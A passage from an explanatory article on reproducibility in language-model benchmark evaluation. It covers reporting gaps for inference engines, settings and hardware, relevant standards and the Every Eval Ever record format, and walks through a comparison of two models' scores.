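Of the papers without code, 36% named the engine, most often transformers or vLLM. Pape and colleagues say about 63% of the accessible repositories had a dependency file, but their total includes the 460 empty or deleted ones. Of the repositories that contained code, 68% had one.

Even Tier 3 requires little detail. A dependency file may list vLLM without a version, and a paper can reach this tier without naming the GPU, the number format or the temperature. The tiers also don't account for some useful information, since the code in a Tier 2 repository may show which engine the authors used, though probably not which version.

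Published scores outside research papers have similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from leaderboards, papers and company reports. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the output limit. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers had provided none.

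### What to publish for each kind of access

Pape and colleagues recommend a different list for each kind of access, because an evaluator can't publish what they can't find out.

| Access | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Engine and version, exact model files and number format, hardware, generation settings, how the prompt and chat template were handled, optimisation settings, and if possible a container or a list of pinned package versions |
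| Managed API | Provider, exact model name, date, all API parameters, and any model revision or system fingerprint |
| Router | Router and API version, routing policy, the provider and model behind each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

For APIs, they advise repeating important evaluations and describing the results as valid for a particular time. They also want evaluators to publish the score for each question, so that others can run paired tests.

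Another recommendation is to choose the engine before the run. No engine was best for every model in Pape and colleagues' experiments, so someone could try several and publish only the highest score. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Qwen3 4B would have scored 38.9% with llama.cpp instead of 35.9% with transformers. The environment record for the published run would be complete and accurate, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other runs. Pape and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately. They suggest that leaderboards run each model on both a reference engine and a fast one where feasible, and publish the difference.

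### What current standards ask for

Governments have mostly published guidance for people to read. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its guidelines for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft emphasises documenting the evaluation's settings, suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions, and treats publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

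The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the EU, is a natural body to make such advice more specific, and its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) goes some way towards this. The paper builds on the NIST draft and tells evaluators to save the model version, the provider, the commit of their code, all relevant settings and "any known serving details". It also warns that compression, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can make a model perform worse than it should. To catch such problems, evaluators can try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores.

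Standards for safety reports are also written for people. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give developers a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the checklist to assess three developers' reports. A program can't use the checklist to match the settings in two reports.

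The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. The requirement doesn't specify a file format, but an environment record would help a company show that it has met it. The inference engine is worth including even in a safety test, because when Pape and colleagues tried adversarial prompts on the DeepSeek model, its measured vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine.

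*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing to a shared machine-readable format, developed with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners. Each evaluation run gets one structured file, which a program checks before adding it to a public database. An optional second file holds the individual answers. The table compares the format with the two most detailed sets of advice.

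| Detail | Pape and colleagues | International Network | Every Eval Ever, version 0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Provider, for an API | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Inference engine | Yes | If known | Optional |
| Temperature and other generation settings | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Number format | Yes | If known | No field of its own |
| GPU | Yes | Not named | No field of its own |
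| Driver | Not named | Not named | No field of its own |
| Evaluation software | Not named | Commit | Required, but may be "unknown" |
| Results for each question | Scores | Full logs | Optional |

If a detail such as the GPU has no field of its own, evaluators can put it in a general field for extra information. But if one person writes "H100" there and another writes "NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3", a program may not recognise that they used the same kind of GPU. Adding named fields for the GPU, driver and number format would fix this.

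### Should the fields be mandatory?

One objection to requiring more fields is the extra work. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists duplicate effort and that few people have adopted them. Every Eval Ever reduces the work with programs that convert the logs of common evaluation tools, including Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, but these converters can't recover information a tool never saved. For the harness, the converter infers the engine from the model type, and the user can enter the engine's name and version by hand.

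Collecting these details automatically costs little compared with running the test again. Reading the GPU's name and saving the package list takes a few seconds. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating an evaluation of 1,000 questions with a mid-priced model costs $0.96, including a second model to grade the answers, but this assumes answers of only 20 tokens. At the same price per token, a reasoning model that writes 9,000 tokens per answer would cost $135 for the output alone.

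Careless entries are harder to prevent. If a form requires a value, someone in a hurry will type anything that lets them submit it. Every Eval Ever requires the name and version of the evaluation software, but accepts "unknown" for both. According to a comment in EvalEval's *Review summary*, from the project's July 2026 review of the format, people who had not used a standard tool entered "a lot of different things" for the software's name. A program can check that a field has an entry, as MLPerf's checker does, but not whether the entry is true.

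Another reviewer wanted to make it mandatory to say whether the model ran locally or through an API, and to link to the weights if they are public. Most existing results lack these details, so applying such rules to everything would exclude them from the database. Batzner and colleagues therefore kept the required fields to a minimum.

A reasonable compromise would be stricter rules for new runs than for results copied from old papers. For a new run, the evaluation tool could fill in the engine, GPU and settings automatically, and the evaluator could mark anything the tool couldn't find as unknown. Leaderboards could then refuse new entries that leave these fields blank, without penalising an evaluator who can't tell which GPU a provider used.

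### How to compare two published scores

Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, which had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, because the evaluation software differed. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. But Epoch AI finds that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs.

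When comparing two scores, the questions and the metric are the first fields to check, because a difference in either may make the comparison meaningless. Batzner and colleagues reran several tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. For one test, none of their questions matched the official ones, even though they had followed the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different examples. Hashes of the questions and reference answers revealed the mismatch.

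A metric's name can mislead too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The usual formula is

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the total prediction error over the text and N is its length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama 2 7B by counting tokens and 8.79 by counting words, although L was the same. The text had about 1.28 tokens per word, which accounts for the whole difference.

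If the questions and metric match, the reader can first check the other differences that are most likely to affect the score. These measurements from earlier studies give a rough guide.

| Difference | Example of a measured effect | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit too low | 56 points on science questions | Artificial Analysis |
| Inference engine and its defaults | Up to 16.6 points on school mathematics | Pape and colleagues |
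| Scaffold | Up to 15 points on coding tasks | Epoch AI |
| Sandbox memory limit | 6 points on command-line tasks | Anthropic |
| GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points on 500 mathematics problems | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPU driver | No published measurement | – |

The order will vary between tests. On a test with short answers, for example, a low output limit may have no effect at all.

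The record should cover the rest of the environment as well as prompts and scaffolds, although some people argue that those two matter so much that the rest is a distraction. For agents, the scaffold should come first. Prompts also vary more than most readers would expect. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In its tests of gpt-oss-120b, though, these differences mattered less than the choice of provider. Epoch AI also notes that effects that look small individually can add up over the whole stack. An evaluation tool that already saves the prompt and scaffold can save the engine's version with almost no extra effort.

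The reader then needs to check whether chance could explain the gap between the scores, using a paired test if the evaluators have published their results for each question.

If an important mismatch remains, rerunning at least part of one test may be the only way to settle the comparison. A reader who can't do that can't tell from the two scores which model is better.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two laboratories each tested a different open-weight model once on the same 500 questions. Model A scored 78.4% and Model B scored 74.8%. Both laboratories published their records and answers.

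| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hash 3c9e…18 | Hash 3c9e…18 |
| Grading code | Commit b20f771 | Commit b20f771 |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.15.0 | Ollama, version not given |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 | Not given |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Answers that reached the limit | 0 | 38 |
| GPU | H100 | A100 |
| Correct answers | 392 | 374 |

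The questions, grading code and temperature match. The output limit is the most worrying mismatch. The engine is the next most worrying, because some versions of Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. The difference in GPUs is less urgent.

From the totals alone, the 95% interval for the gap is about −2 to +9 points, too wide to support a conclusion. Only Model A was right on 41 questions and only Model B was right on 23, so pairing the results by question narrows the interval to about 0.5 to 6.7 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and someone who stopped here would probably conclude that Model A is better.

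But all 38 of Model B's unfinished answers counted as wrong, and Model A got 24 of those questions right. On the other 462 questions, Model B was ahead by 374 to 368, so the output limit could have reversed the ranking. Leaving out the 38 questions would not make the comparison fair, because questions that need long answers are often the hard ones.

The useful rerun that takes the least compute is to continue the 38 saved answers from where they stopped, using the same settings and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Restarting them could bias the result, because some of the new answers might be shorter and easier to get right. If 22 of the continued answers are correct, Model B's total rises to 396, or 79.2%. That is only four questions more than Model A's total, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

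The repetition penalty is still unknown. If the laboratory can look up its version of Ollama and finds the penalty was 1.1, it would need to rerun all 500 questions, because the penalty could have affected any answer. Without that information, a reader can tell that the published lead of 3.6 points came largely from the output limit, but not which model is better.

The example also shows that a complete record can give false assurance. If both laboratories had used an 8,000-token limit, this field would have matched, and a reader quickly comparing the records would have seen no problem. The limit could still have hurt one model more than the other if that model wrote longer answers. An environment record also can't show whether a model saw the questions during training or whether the questions are any good. Leaderboards that give a badge for complete records should make clear that the badge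 covers only the reporting.

### What pooled records could show

A single comparison can reveal a large effect, such as that of an output limit, but detecting a small one takes many more runs. In the earlier example with 198 questions, the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 3.6 points from chance alone, so one pair of runs could not detect a 1.5-point drop caused by a driver. If 50 evaluators each published a pair of runs that differed only in the driver, the average difference would have a standard error of 3.6/√50, or about 0.5 points, and a 1.5-point drop would be fairly clear.

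Pooled records could also help locate a fault. Someone who tested only Qwen3 4B on Ollama would not have noticed the extra token at the start of the prompt, because that model was unaffected. With results for many models, an analyst could see that Ollama lowered the scores of some models but not others, and look for what the affected models had in common. Similarly, if ten evaluators' scores for one API model fell in the same week, a change at the provider would be a more likely cause than ten separate mistakes.

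Batzner and colleagues have already used the Every Eval Ever database to compare agent scaffolds by cost as well as accuracy. With GPT-5.4, the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds reached the same accuracy on the CocoaBench test, but Codex cost less. On a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Code was cheaper than the benchmark's own scaffold for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

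The data on serving stacks are still far too sparse. The database held about 230,000 results in May 2026, but only about 2,400 included the name of the platform that ran the model. Some others may include the name of a local engine instead, but most results came from papers, which rarely give either. There are also few repeated measurements to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a result from only one party.

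Even with more records, an analyst might attribute an engine's effect to a new driver, because people who install the driver often have newer GPUs and engines too. Phoronix's pooled hardware results have the same problem. The same run may also reach the database through two leaderboards and be counted as independent confirmation. Every Eval Ever flags likely duplicates but leaves analysts to decide which ones to remove. If people are more likely to upload surprising scores than ordinary ones, the average will be wrong however many scores there are. Pooled records are therefore best for identifying possible causes, such as a particular driver version, which someone with a suitable machine can then test by changing only that version.
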